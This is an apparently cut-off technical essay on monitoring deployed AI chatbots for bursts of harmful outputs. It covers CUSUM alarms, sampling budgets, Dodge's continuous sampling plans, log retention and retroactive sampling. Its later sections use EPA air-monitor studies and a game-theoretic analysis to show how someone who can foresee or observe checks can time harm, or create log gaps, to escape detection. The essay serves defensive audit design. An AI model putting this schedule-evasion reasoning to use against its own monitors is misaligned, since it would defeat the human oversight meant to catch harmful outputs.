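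The auditor must list the groups to test before looking at the finds. An auditor who first notices that three finds came from new accounts writing in Portuguese, and then tests that combination, has in effect searched every combination they might have noticed.

Finds from one account are rarely independent. A person who keeps rephrasing the same dangerous request can produce three finds in an hour while the system behaves as usual. Those finds may justify action against the account, but they are weak evidence of a fault in the system. When looking for a fault, the auditor can count only one find per account.

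If there are many overlapping groups and windows, a computer can calculate the correction by shuffling. It randomly reassigns the "harmful" labels among the reviewed outputs, leaving each output's time, language and version unchanged, then repeats the entire search and records the strongest cluster. It does this 999 times. If no more than nine shuffles produce a cluster at least as strong as the strongest one in the real record, the probability of getting such a cluster by chance is at most 1%.

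### Traffic that looks like a burst

Daily traffic cycles also produce clusters. If the auditor reviews a fixed fraction of outputs and half of the day's traffic comes within six hours, the finds will be more concentrated in those hours. The expected number of chance triples within an hour over 90 days then rises from 0.010 to 0.022, so an auditor who assumes even traffic will have more than twice as many false alarms as intended. Shuffling the labels avoids this problem because it preserves the times of the reviewed outputs.

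A surge in traffic can have a much larger effect. If volume rises fourteenfold for a day, as Grok's image output did for nine days, the auditor expects seven finds instead of 0.5. The chance of six or more finds, enough to raise the alarm, is then 70%, even though the share of harmful outputs has not changed. The alarm is false if the auditor is watching only for a rise in that share, but not if the number of harmful outputs also matters.

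A count per hour responds to such a surge, but a CUSUM updated once per reviewed output does not, because it measures only the share of reviews that are finds. It makes sense to use both and compare them when an alarm goes off. The cause is probably traffic if only the count has risen, and a change in the system or its users if both have.

The share of harmful outputs can also follow a cycle, for example if people ask riskier questions at night. Hospitals have a similar problem because some patients are much more likely than others to have a bad outcome, so they use a risk-adjusted CUSUM, which gives each patient a separate baseline probability. An auditor can give each output its own baseline in the same way. Suppose the baseline is 1% for questions about chemicals, instead of 0.1%, and a burst multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor as before. A find then adds 3.55 to the score instead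 of 3.91, and a harmless result subtracts 0.42 instead of 0.05. Two finds about chemicals must come within six such reviews of each other to raise the alarm. The same adjustment lets the auditor combine outputs that a screen has flagged with randomly chosen ones, which have a much lower baseline.

### Monitoring with few human reviews

Human reviews are expensive, and a small budget delays alarms in two ways. Evidence accumulates slowly, and the auditor must wait for the next review before learning anything at all. If the reviewer reads every hundredth output and a burst starts just after a review, 99 outputs go by before the next one. Cao proves a lower limit on the worst-case average delay for any rule that chooses what to review using only earlier reviews. Measured in outputs, and leaving out smaller terms, it is

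(ln A)/h + 1/b,

where b is the share of outputs reviewed, A is a number that the auditor sets higher to make false alarms rarer, and h here is the average evidence per output that the risk has risen above a safety limit. The first term is the delay if the auditor reviewed everything. Cao used language models in developing the proofs, which makes an independent check especially desirable.

The delay was much longer than this limit in a simulation where the risk rose from 7% to 14% and the risk limit was 10%. For the rules that Cao plotted, the extra delay compared with reviewing everything was 33 to 39 times 1/b. The fastest of 12 rules that used only past reviews took 4,692 outputs to raise an alarm at the largest budget and 20,601 at the smallest.

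Cao's remedy is to have a computer monitor all the inputs, which takes almost no resources, and trigger intensive review when they change. The alarm still depends only on the reviews, because a change in inputs may be harmless. In one of Cao's examples, a model was trained on Californian census data to predict incomes. Inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from the Californian ones by similar amounts, but the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. In the simulation, the input trigger kept the delay near 1,300 outputs at every budget. In tests on census data with harmful changes in the inputs, the best of three rules that used only past reviews took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the input trigger.

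But the trigger is useless if the inputs stay the same, as they can after a faulty update. When xAI brought back Grok's discarded instructions in July 2025, users' posts did not have to change for the replies to become harmful. In one test with unchanged inputs and a budget of 0.2%, the trigger missed the change in all 500 runs of 200,000 outputs each. A rule based on past reviews missed it in only two runs, and a combination of both methods missed it in 49. The trigger can also waste the budget. After the harmless change to inputs from DC, it flagged about 99.8% of outputs for review.

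Another way to save human effort is to let a machine label most of the outputs and use a few human labels to correct it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use one human label and 15 machine labels at every time step. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate at each step is

(machine's error rate on the 15) + (human's result − machine's result on the same output).

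If the machine finds too many errors, the second part is negative on average and cancels the excess. The estimate is right on average however bad the machine is, but a good machine makes it less noisy. The monitor averages all the estimates since it started and calculates a lower confidence bound for that average. It raises an alarm when this bound is higher than an upper bound on the normal error rate plus a tolerance. However long monitoring continues, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, which was 25% by default in the experiments.

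In one experiment, the monitored system was a small language model answering multiple-choice and similar questions. The researchers introduced harder questions at step 200, and the true average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 when it used only the human labels. The alarm came earlier with better machine labellers, at step 509 on average with the weakest of five and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

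This guarantee concerns the average since monitoring began, so it does not cover short bursts. Suppose the monitor has run for 10,000 steps at the normal rate of 0.1%, the tolerance is one percentage point, and a burst lasts 100 steps. Even if every output in the burst is harmful, the average rises by only 0.99 points, which is within the tolerance. By the method's definition nothing harmful has happened, so an alarm during the burst would count as a false alarm, and the guarantee makes false alarms unlikely.

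The delay also grows with the length of the record. In the language-model experiment, the average took 80 steps to cross the limit after 200 normal ones. If the harder questions had come after 2,000 normal steps and raised the error rate by the same amount, the average would have taken 800 steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they aim to detect persistent degradation, and point to other methods for momentary violations. An auditor could restart the average every day, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance for the year at 25%, the auditor would have to limit each day's chance to less than 0.07%, which would require much wider confidence bounds.

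### Guarantees for single conversations

A monitor can avoid this dilution by judging every conversation separately. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple design of this sort. A second model, the verifier, scores the safety of an answer or conversation as it unfolds, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below a threshold. The researchers used labelled examples to find the highest threshold that would flag no more than a preset share of the safe ones, with a correction for the limited number of examples.

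The results depended mainly on the verifier. With a verifier specially trained for a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, the monitor caught nearly all the unsafe ones. With a general-purpose verifier called Llama Guard, tested on conversations in which people had deliberately tried to make a model misbehave, it caught fewer than 80%, even when the researchers allowed many false alarms. The simple threshold generally raised alarms earlier in the conversation than more elaborate statistical tests.

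Such a monitor can react to the first harmful conversation of a burst, however short the burst is. But its guarantee limits only the chance of a false alarm on each safe conversation, so with a 5% limit and a million safe conversations a day, it may flag 50,000 of them. The guarantee also holds only if new conversations resemble the labelled examples, and a faulty update or a newly discovered trick can make them differ just when a burst begins. Schirmer and colleagues can instead set the threshold to limit missed detections, but that guarantee depends on the same condition.

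Even for single conversations, the limit holds only if it accounts for every point at which the monitor could raise an alarm. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each action, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 18% of harmless 20-action tasks. Gao (2026) makes this point in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* about monitors that read the internal activity of AI agents. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new data. The same monitor had a 92% chance of scoring a random harmful case above a random harmless one, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases.

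The auditor can look for a burst by counting flags. If the monitor flags 5% of safe conversations and 80% of harmful ones, a service with a million conversations a day has about 2,086 flags in an average hour, and chance typically moves this count by about 45. If one conversation in 200 becomes harmful, the hourly count rises by about 150, which is more than three times the usual variation and easy to notice in steady traffic. A burst of 30 harmful conversations in an hour adds only about 23 flags, too few to stand out. To detect a burst that small, reviewers have to read the most suspicious flagged conversations and confirm which are harmful, so that the alarm rule can use a few confirmed cases instead of thousands of uncertain flags.

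## Sampling more after a warning, and looking back

After finding a harmful output, the reviewer can read more of the outputs that follow it, or go back through earlier unread ones if they were saved. The figures below assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful output they read.

### Dodge's plan for production lines

Harold Dodge published a rule of this kind for factory production lines in 1943. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes the rule, known as CSP-1, and the many plans that grew out of it. The inspector starts by examining every item. After i sound items in a row, the inspector examines only a fraction f of items. When one of these is defective, the inspector goes back to examining every item until i in a row are sound again. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) adds that the inspector rejects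 each defective item found, or sets it aside for correction, and accepts all the others.

Suppose a small chatbot service produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 0.1% are harmful normally and 5% during a burst. With f = 2%, the reviewer reads about 200 outputs a day while sampling. A burst of 200 harmful outputs lasts almost ten hours, and the reviewer misses all of them with probability 0.98^200, or 1.8%. A burst of 20 lasts about an hour, and the reviewer misses all of them with probability 67%. A reviewer who always reads 2% would have the same chances, because CSP-1 raises the sampling rate only after the reviewer finds a harmful output.

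Sampling more after the first find can make a large difference. A reviewer who always reads 2% misses 196 of the 200 harmful outputs on average. With CSP-1, the reviewer misses about 48, nearly all of them before the first find. For the burst of 20, CSP-1 reduces the average number missed only from 19.6 to 16.3.

These averages assume that the reviewer keeps reading every output until the burst ends. If i is too small, a chance run of harmless outputs can send the reviewer back to sampling in the middle of the burst.

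| Harmless outputs in a row before sampling resumes (i) | Average outputs read before sampling resumes, at 5% harmful | Average share of outputs read in ordinary times |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 240 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 3,400 | 2.2% |
| 200 | 570,000 | 2.4% |

Here i = 200 is a good choice. In ordinary times it adds only about 40 reviews a day, and the reviewer has almost no chance of stopping too early in a ten-hour burst. But reading every output during the burst means reviewing 417 an hour. For a service with a million outputs a day, it would mean 41,667 an hour, so only an automatic reviewer could follow the plan.

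### The quality guarantee

Dodge designed the plan to limit the average share of defective items that get past the inspector. If a constant share p of items is defective, the inspector examines on average a share

F = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i]

of all items, and a share p(1 − F) is both defective and unexamined. When p is small, few items are defective in the first place, and when p is large, the inspector examines almost everything. The worst case lies in between. With f = 2% and i = 200, it occurs at p = 1.55%, where 1.06% of all items are defective and get past the inspector. No other constant defect rate gives a higher figure.

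A burst violates the assumption of a constant rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without it, although not the one Dodge gave. For inspectors who draw each item independently with probability f, the case that Derman and colleagues also worked out, Hryniewicz gives the limit as

(1/f − 1) / (1/f + i).

The formula describes the worst possible arrangement of defects. Suppose every output is harmful while the reviewer samples and harmless while the reviewer reads everything. With f = 2%, an average of 49 harmful outputs pass unread before the reviewer draws one. The reviewer then reads 200 harmless outputs and returns to sampling. Of every 250 outputs, 49 are harmful and unread, or 19.6%, which is more than 18 times Dodge's limit.

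Hardly any real fault would follow the reviewer's schedule so closely. Hryniewicz reports that critics find the assumption unrealistic, and that White showed in 1965 that it amounts to an all-knowing "evil demon" running the process. Hryniewicz prefers a measure that Hillier proposed in 1964 for a process that runs at an acceptable rate and then suddenly gets worse. It measures how many defective items can get past the inspector after the jump, on average, beyond the number that Dodge's limit would allow. For f = 2% and i = 200, Hillier's formula gives at most 46, however bad the new rate is and however long it lasts. This is the most useful of the three guarantees for an auditor worried about bursts, but it is still an average, and in 1.8% of bursts of 200 defective items, all 200 get past.

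When choosing f, Dodge also required that if the defect rate suddenly jumps to p, the chance of finding no defects in the next N items, (1 − fp)^N, must stay below a chosen limit. For the one-hour burst, with N = 400 and p = 5%, keeping this chance below 5% requires f to be about 15%, so the auditor would have to read 1,500 outputs a day.

All these guarantees apply to items that leave the factory after inspection. A chatbot's reply usually reaches the user at once, so finding it harmful does not prevent the harm. The guarantees protect users only if the system holds back each selected output until the reviewer approves it.

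### Waiting for a second defect

Factories found it disruptive to switch to full inspection after every defect, so in 1951 Dodge and Torrey proposed CSP-2. After the first defect, the inspector keeps sampling at the same rate and switches to full inspection only if another defect turns up within the next k sampled items, where k is usually equal to i. According to Hryniewicz, CSP-2 tolerates an occasional defect but does not protect well enough against a sudden drop in quality, so Dodge and Torrey added CSP-3. Under CSP-3, the inspector also examines the four items right after the first defect and switches to full inspection at once if any of them is defective.

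In the burst of 20 harmful outputs, CSP-1 leads to full reading 33% of the time, but CSP-2 does so only 6% of the time because it needs two finds from a 2% sample. CSP-3 raises this only to about 11%, because at a harm rate of 5%, the four extra outputs it inspects include a harmful one only 19% of the time. If half of the outputs were harmful, they would include one 94% of the time. The extra inspections therefore suit faults that affect most outputs, such as a broken machine or a chatbot that has gone wrong for nearly everyone, but not a fault that affects one reply in 20.

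Other plans save effort by sampling less after a long clean record. Lieberman and Solomon published one with several sampling rates in 1955. Lowering f from 2% to 0.5% raises the chance of missing the whole burst of 200 from 1.8% to 37%. A clean record is a good reason to lower f only if a future burst is less likely after such a record.

Derman and colleagues changed how the inspector treats the items that come just before a detected defect. In one of their plans, which Hryniewicz calls CSP-5, the inspector divides the stream into blocks of 1/f items and examines one item at random from each. If that item is defective, the inspector examines the rest of its block before switching to full inspection. With blocks of 50 and i = 200, this lowers the worst-case limit from 19.6% to 9.5%.

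If 5% of outputs are harmful, a block of 50 contains only two or three harmful ones. An auditor with a log can go back much further, for example until 200 outputs in a row are harmless. This recovers the whole burst whenever the auditor has caught any of it.

| Average number of harmful outputs that nobody reads | Always 2% | CSP-1 | CSP-1 and reading back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of 200 | 196 | 48 | 3.5 |
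| Burst of 20 | 19.6 | 16.3 | 13.4 |

### Skipping outputs while the evidence is low

CSP-1 has only two reading rates and no rule for raising an alarm. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, use one score to decide both when to raise an alarm and which outputs to read. Their data-efficient CUSUM works like the ordinary one while the score is zero or above. Unlike the ordinary score, theirs can fall below zero, and the auditor then stops reading. Each skipped output raises the score by a small fixed amount, μ, and the auditor resumes reading when the score is back at zero. The score cannot fall below −h, so no pause is longer than h/μ + 1 outputs.

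In the earlier CUSUM example with a threshold of 5, a harmless result subtracts 0.050 from the score. If μ is 0.001, the auditor skips 51 outputs after each harmless result at a score of zero, and so reads about 2% of outputs in ordinary times. After a find, the auditor reads every output until either a second find raises the alarm or 78 harmless results in a row bring the score below zero. With yes-or-no results, the method is very close to CSP-1 with i = 78, plus an alarm.

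Banerjee and Veeravalli compared their rule with an ordinary CUSUM that skips observations at random. They simulated observations from a normal distribution whose mean rose by 0.75 standard deviations. When both rules used half the observations before the change, their rule raised the alarm considerably sooner. Its delay was only slightly longer than with a CUSUM that used every observation. Using a quarter of the observations added about six time steps to the delay.

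The advantage over random skipping is also large in the chatbot example. In the one-hour burst of 400 outputs, 20 of them harmful, the data-efficient rule raises an alarm about 30% of the time. An ordinary CUSUM that reads one output in 52 at random does so only 6% of the time, with about the same number of false alarms. Both rules have roughly a one-in-three chance of finding a first harmful output, but the data-efficient rule then has the auditor read every output, so a second find soon follows.

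Banerjee and Veeravalli also prove that their rule is asymptotically optimal. For a given share of observations read before the change, its average delay is at most a fixed amount longer than that of a CUSUM that reads every observation, however rare the auditor wants false alarms to be. Both delays grow as false alarms become rarer, so the fixed amount becomes negligible in comparison.

In the example, the fixed amount is large. If the harm rate rises to 5% and stays there, a CUSUM applied to every output raises the alarm after 41 outputs on average, and the data-efficient rule does so after about 1,030. The ordinary CUSUM would be that slow only if its threshold were near 150, and false alarms would then be more than 10^60 outputs apart. Banerjee and Veeravalli acknowledge that the proof does not guarantee good performance at moderate false-alarm rates.

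The proof covers only changes that last until the alarm, so a pause can delay their detection but never prevent it. It doesn't help with a burst that fits inside a pause. A run of 40 consecutive harmful outputs has a 23% chance of falling entirely within one of the 51-output pauses, in which case it does not affect the score. With graded results, such as a screen's scores, a very reassuring output also leads to a longer pause than a mildly reassuring one. That makes sense for judging whether a change has already happened, but a harmless reply at noon provides very little evidence about an update that goes live at 12:01.

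The auditor should therefore set the floor so that the longest pause is shorter than the shortest run of harmful outputs worth catching. To be sure of reading at least one output in every run of 20, the auditor must read every 20th output in ordinary times, which raises the floor from 2% to 5%.

### Choosing which stream to watch

The auditor may also have to divide the reading among several streams, such as languages or model versions. Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, propose a rule for this. With a small probability ε, the auditor chooses a stream at random. Otherwise, the auditor chooses the stream that would give the most information about the change that currently looks most likely. In the limit of rare false alarms, the average delay is at most 8/(1 − ε) times a theoretical minimum, or ten times if ε is 20%.

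*Sequential anomaly detection under sampling constraints* (Tsopelakos and Fellouris, 2021) studies how to identify which of several sources are anomalous. At each step, the authors sample each source with a probability that depends on which ones currently seem anomalous. In their simulations, this was usually much faster than sampling the sources in turn.

Both papers assume that the anomaly persists, so the auditor has time to find the right stream. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 outputs an hour from 20 languages, and for one hour 20% of the Portuguese outputs are harmful. If the reviewer reads five from each language, the chance of seeing a harmful one is 67%. If a rule with ε = 20% has concentrated on Finnish after an earlier harmful output there, only the 20 outputs chosen at random can reveal the burst, and the chance is 18%. A fixed minimum of three outputs from each language would raise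 the chance to 49% and leave 40 outputs for the suspect language.

### Saving the records after a symptom appears

All these rules apply to outputs that the system has yet to produce, but by the time the auditor finds the first harmful output, the start of the burst has passed. Engineers who run large computer systems have the same problem with rare failures, because by the time a request fails, it is too late to start recording what led to the failure.

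There are two established ways to choose which requests to record in detail. With head sampling, the system selects requests as they arrive, usually at random. This adds little overhead, but at a rate of 0.1%, it captures only about one failure in a thousand. With tail sampling, every machine sends its complete records to a central collector, which selects what to keep after the request has finished. This can capture exactly the failures, but the network and the collector must handle every record.

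*The Benefit of Hindsight*, by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, describes a third method, retroactive sampling, and a system called Hindsight that uses it. Each machine keeps full records of every request in its own memory and at first sends nothing to the collector. When a program detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow response, it fires a trigger. A coordinator then follows "breadcrumbs", the addresses the request left as it moved between machines, to find and contact the machines that handled it. Each one sends its part of the record to the collector. If no trigger fires, newer records eventually overwrite the old ones. The researchers compare this to a dashboard camera that saves the last hour of footage after a jolt.

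They tested the methods on a benchmark of 93 services, modelled on request records from the Chinese company Alibaba, and labelled a random 1% of requests as the failures to capture. The table also includes a version of tail sampling in which the application waits for a busy collector instead of dropping records.

| Method | Failures captured in full | Loss of peak capacity | Highest network use |
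|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | Very small | 1.4 MB/s |
| Tail sampling | About 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB/s |
| Tail sampling with waiting | At most 47 a second, at 6,000 requests a second | 42% | 72 MB/s |
| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load | Under 3.5% | 2.6 MB/s |

Hindsight saved the records of 99–100% of known failures. This figure is not a detection probability, because the benchmark itself labelled the failures and fired the triggers as soon as the requests finished. Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to problems whose symptoms a program can recognise shortly after the cause.

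The trigger also has to fire before the records disappear. With 100 megabytes of memory per machine, Hindsight saved more than 90% of the records when the trigger was up to three seconds late, but less than 20% when it was 6.4 seconds late. The default of one gigabyte holds about a minute of records.

Hindsight can also save the records of neighbouring requests. In one test, the researchers sent a file system a burst of ten resource-intensive requests, which held up the ordinary requests behind them. The first symptom was a long wait for an ordinary request that hadn't caused the delay. Hindsight saved the records of the ten requests before each trigger, which captured all ten resource-intensive requests and 17 unrelated ones. Tail sampling would struggle to do this because related records may go to different collectors.

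Hindsight gives each type of trigger its own share of the capacity, so a faulty trigger need not prevent it from saving records for the others. When one trigger fired for half of all requests, Hindsight still saved nearly all the records for two rarer triggers.

### Keeping AI outputs long enough to look back

A harmful reply rarely causes an error message, and people may not recognise it as harmful until hours or weeks later. An operator who wants to look back at a burst therefore needs to keep records for much longer than Hindsight does. Storing text for that long is cheap. At ten kilobytes per record, a million outputs a day come to 300 gigabytes in 30 days, which fits on one ordinary disk.

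The record should include the full conversation, the time, the exact model version, any actions the system took with tools, and the hidden instructions in force. Grok's harmful replies in July 2025 came from a change to its instructions, which a reviewer could not have identified from the replies alone.

The operator must keep each record for at least as long as it can take to discover a burst and stop deleting records. Suppose an auditor draws a random sample of outputs once a week, takes two days to read it and needs another day to confirm a finding. The first output of a burst may then be ten days old when the operator suspends deletion. A seven-day log would have lost up to three days of outputs, which could include all of a 16-hour burst.

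The two Grok cases call for keeping logs for very different periods. A one-day log would have saved all the antisemitic replies, because xAI noticed them the next morning. CCDH published its estimate of the sexualised images 24 days after the flood of them began. Those images were public, but an auditor who learned of a similar flood in private conversations 24 days after it began would have needed a log going back at least that far.

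A confirmed find, a jump in the number of flagged outputs, a cluster of complaints, a journalist's question, or the discovery that a faulty update went live can each serve as a trigger. Triggers that do not depend on the random sample raise the detection probability. If the 2% sample catches 33% of bursts of 20, and users independently report half of all such bursts, the operator learns of 67% of them. A faulty update can serve as a trigger even if no one has seen a harmful output, because the operator can tell from the release log which hours to save.

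Once a trigger fires, the operator should save everything from the affected period, not just the suspicious conversations. The reviewer can then estimate the harm rate during the burst from a random sample of that period's outputs. The operator saved these outputs because of the burst, so they cannot be used to estimate the ordinary harm rate. The auditor still needs a random sample that runs all the time for that estimate. Hindsight can likewise keep ordinary head samples alongside the records that its triggers save.

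Privacy is a tighter limit than storage. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their finances and their colleagues, and a thief or a curious employee with access to a 30-day log could read 30 million of the service's exchanges. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose it was collected for requires. An operator may also have promised users that it will erase a conversation when they delete it, or promised business customers that it will store nothing. It can review those business customers' outputs only as the system produces them.

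When the operator must delete the text, it may still be able to keep the time, the model version and the screen's score, if its promises allow this. An auditor could then see that flags had jumped between 2 and 3 a.m., but nobody could read the replies to confirm the harm or run a better screen on them later. Deletions by users also leave gaps in the log. If the people who received the most harmful replies are the most likely to delete them, the log will understate the burst.

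An operator can keep exchanges for longer without storing more in total by saving a smaller share of them. Hindsight can be set up similarly, since recording half of the requests doubles the time before newer records overwrite them. The table shows four ways for the million-a-day service to hold three million outputs at a time. For each, it gives the average number of outputs still available from a brief burst of 200 harmful ones, depending on when the trigger fires.

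| What the operator keeps | Trigger after 1 day | After 5 days | After 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for 3 days | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| A random 30% for 10 days | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| A random 10% for 30 days | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Everything for 2 days, then a random 3.6% for 28 more | 200 | 7 | 7 |

The last plan keeps a full record for alarms that come quickly, and usually enough evidence to confirm a burst discovered weeks later. Seven outputs would not be enough to identify everyone who received a harmful reply. To warn or compensate those people, the operator needs the full record, so it must either discover bursts within two days or store more private conversations.

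## When the checks can be anticipated

The comparisons of schedules so far assumed that bursts begin independently of the checks. But a person who can predict a check may hold back until it is over, and the auditor's sample will then miss the harm they cause at other times. The best measurements of the size of this effect come from air-quality regulation in the United States.

### Air monitors that run every sixth day

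Under the Clean Air Act, American counties must keep particles in the air below legal limits. State and local agencies run the monitors used to check compliance. Many monitors collect particles on a filter, which a technician has to fetch and a laboratory has to weigh. To save money, the EPA allows many sites to run their monitors only one day in six. In 1993 this cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring.

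The monitoring dates rotate through all seven days of the week, so they don't always fall at the same point in a weekly cycle of traffic or production. But for years, EPA published them on its website in advance, so any factory manager or local official could look up the next one.

To find out whether anyone used the calendar, *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compares air pollution on days when the monitors were on and off. It uses satellite measurements, taken at about 10:30 each morning, of how much sunlight the particles in the air blocked. The data cover 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. On average, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days. It was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth, when the monitors were on.

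Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring calendar is the obvious explanation. Zou tested this explanation in places where nobody had a reason to respond to the calendar. There was no gap around sites that monitored every day, or around more than 800 monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. At 490 sites that closed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after the closure. Pollution rose on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to unmonitored ones.

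The 1.6% gap is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends, but it is an average over 13 years and hundreds of counties. When a county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the gap was more than 7%. When the air had recently been clean, there was almost no gap. If a 7% gap lasted all year and ground-level particles followed the satellite readings, the true average at a monitor that recorded 14.5 would be about 15.3, and the county would pass when it should have failed.

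Factories may have contributed, since large gaps were more common where many firms made wood products, an industry that often runs below full capacity. But a factory does not usually see last month's monitor readings, and many factories would have had to act together. Local governments have the readings and bear the penalties when a county fails. They can also issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and use less energy. Zou examined 6,232 such warnings from 2004 to 2013 and found that they were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. That amounts to only about 100 extra warnings, too few to explain the whole gap, but they are direct evidence of what officials did.

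### What EPA's inspectors found

The EPA Office of Inspector General later made a similar comparison in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which covers 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. The office took daily pollution estimates from a model that combines satellite readings, ground monitors and weather data. Pollution was on average 9% higher when sites that run one day in three were offline, and 4% higher when daily sites were offline. The office also tested 877 sites individually. Average air quality was significantly worse on offline days at 151 of 423 intermittent sites (35.7%) and at 22 of 609 daily sites (3.6%).

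These results do not fully confirm the earlier ones. At one-in-three-day sites, Zou had found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. The inspectors' analysis of one-in-six-day sites was inconclusive. In their national comparison, they considered only whether a site was online, not weather, season or differences between places, and they included days of wildfire smoke. They acknowledge that their method may have made the percentages inaccurate. EPA replied that its analyses did not support the findings, but did not share those analyses with the inspectors.

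The site-by-site test is better evidence that something is wrong at the intermittent sites. Of the 168 sites with a significant difference, 151 had worse air when offline and 17 had worse air when online. Chance alone would have produced a more even split.

The 4% average difference at the daily sites is harder to explain, because these sites have no scheduled days off to exploit. They go offline for repairs, maintenance and faults. The inspectors suggest that an agency could schedule maintenance for a day when it expects bad air, but they found no improper use of the codes that explain missing data. In the site-by-site test, 22 daily sites had worse air when offline and 24 had worse air when online, so the average difference may have an innocent cause, such as the season in which monitors tend to fail. The inspectors say that none of their results indicates malicious behaviour at any specific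 site.

The inspectors recommended that EPA give the calendar only to the agencies and laboratories that need it. EPA agreed and stopped publishing new calendars in December 2024, and its *Sampling Schedule Calendar* page now refers readers to regional contacts for dates from 2025 onwards. The inspectors also recommended that EPA regularly use other measurements to compare online and offline days, and follow up on suspicious sites. In Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?*, an interview about the findings, assistant inspector general Paul Bergstrand could not say whether EPA was using such methods. EPA promised the inspectors a screening tool by 30 January 2026.

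The second recommendation is more useful. A secret calendar with a regular pattern does not stay secret for long, because anyone who learns one date can work out the rest. Local agencies also still receive the calendar, even though the public warnings suggest that some of them had responded to it.

A company can learn as much from live monitoring results as from a sampling schedule. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, in 2017 Texas gave a company readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes, and a news organisation alleged that the company used them to adjust its emissions. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access and withdrew it after receiving a complaint.

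### Monitors that stop when pollution is coming

An agency can switch off the monitor instead of changing the pollution. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A nearby air monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. EPA attributed the gap to an equipment fault.

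Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined the same monitor around 21 earlier and later pollution alerts. It normally produced data on 88% of days, but that figure fell by 28.6 percentage points on the day of an alert and the day before. When the researchers moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times, only 1.4% of these shuffles produced a change as large as the real one over the week around the alerts.

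They repeated the test on 1,359 monitors that were supposed to run every day. It singled out 11.7% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so up to four in ten of the monitors singled out may be false positives. The excess came from monitors that ran less often around alerts. Chance would not explain why 60% of the monitors singled out were in just 14 metropolitan areas, or why they were more common in counties that had broken the legal limits.

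EPA officials said that agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for periods of high pollution. This may be true, but the record still understates pollution. Using readings from nearby monitors, Mu and colleagues estimated that pollution was above 15 micrograms on 23% of the missing days at the suspicious monitors. At the other monitors, pollution levels appeared similar on missing and recorded days.

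The rules impose little penalty for such gaps. A monitor may usually miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings, and EPA averages the rest. An agency with a perfect forecast could leave out the 22 worst days of every quarter. Mu and colleagues contrast this with EPA's Acid Rain Program, which regulates power stations. If a station records sulphur dioxide in fewer than 90% of hours, EPA fills the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. Missing data then usually make the station look worse, and compliance has been nearly perfect.

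An auditor needs a similar rule for gaps in an AI system's log. A log that is 99% complete is missing about 88 hours a year, enough to hide five 16-hour bursts. If the operator loses an hour of records, the auditor can assume the hour was as bad as the worst recorded hour of the past month until other evidence shows otherwise. The auditor should also check whether gaps coincide with risky events. Suppose a company releases 50 updates a year, on separate days, and its log has ten short gaps. If the gaps are unrelated to the updates, one or two should fall within 24 hours after a release. The chance of five or more is about 0.7%, so the auditor should ask for an explanation if five do.

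### Schedules against someone who picks the moment

Suppose again that checks come every T hours on average, that each is instantaneous, and that any check during a burst reveals it. An offender now chooses when to start a burst of d hours, where d is at most T. The offender knows how the auditor sets the schedule but not the results of the random draws.

If the auditor makes one check at a random moment in each block of T hours, and the offender never sees the checks, the worst burst lies half in one block and half in the next. Each half escapes its block's check with probability 1 − d/(2T), so the auditor catches the burst with probability

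1 − [1 − d/(2T)]².

Suppose a monitor checks once at a random time in each interval of length T. A burst of length T is hardest to catch if it starts midway through an interval, and the monitor then catches it with probability 75%. The same schedule catches 83% of bursts of this length that start at a time unrelated to the checks. If the monitor instead checks at independent random times, averaging one check per T, it catches a burst of length d with probability 1 − e^(−d/T), or 63% when d = T, whenever the burst starts.

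The comparison changes if the offender can see each check as it happens, for example because an inspector arrives in person. With one check per block, the offender is then safe for the rest of the block. A patient offender can wait for a block in which the check comes early, which leaves almost all of it safe. Independent random times do not have this weakness. The chance that no check comes in the next T hours is always 37%, whether the last one was a minute or a week ago, so the offender cannot use one check to predict the next.

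The table gives the lowest chance of catching a burst that lasts just under T hours.

| Schedule | Offender never sees a check | Offender sees every check |
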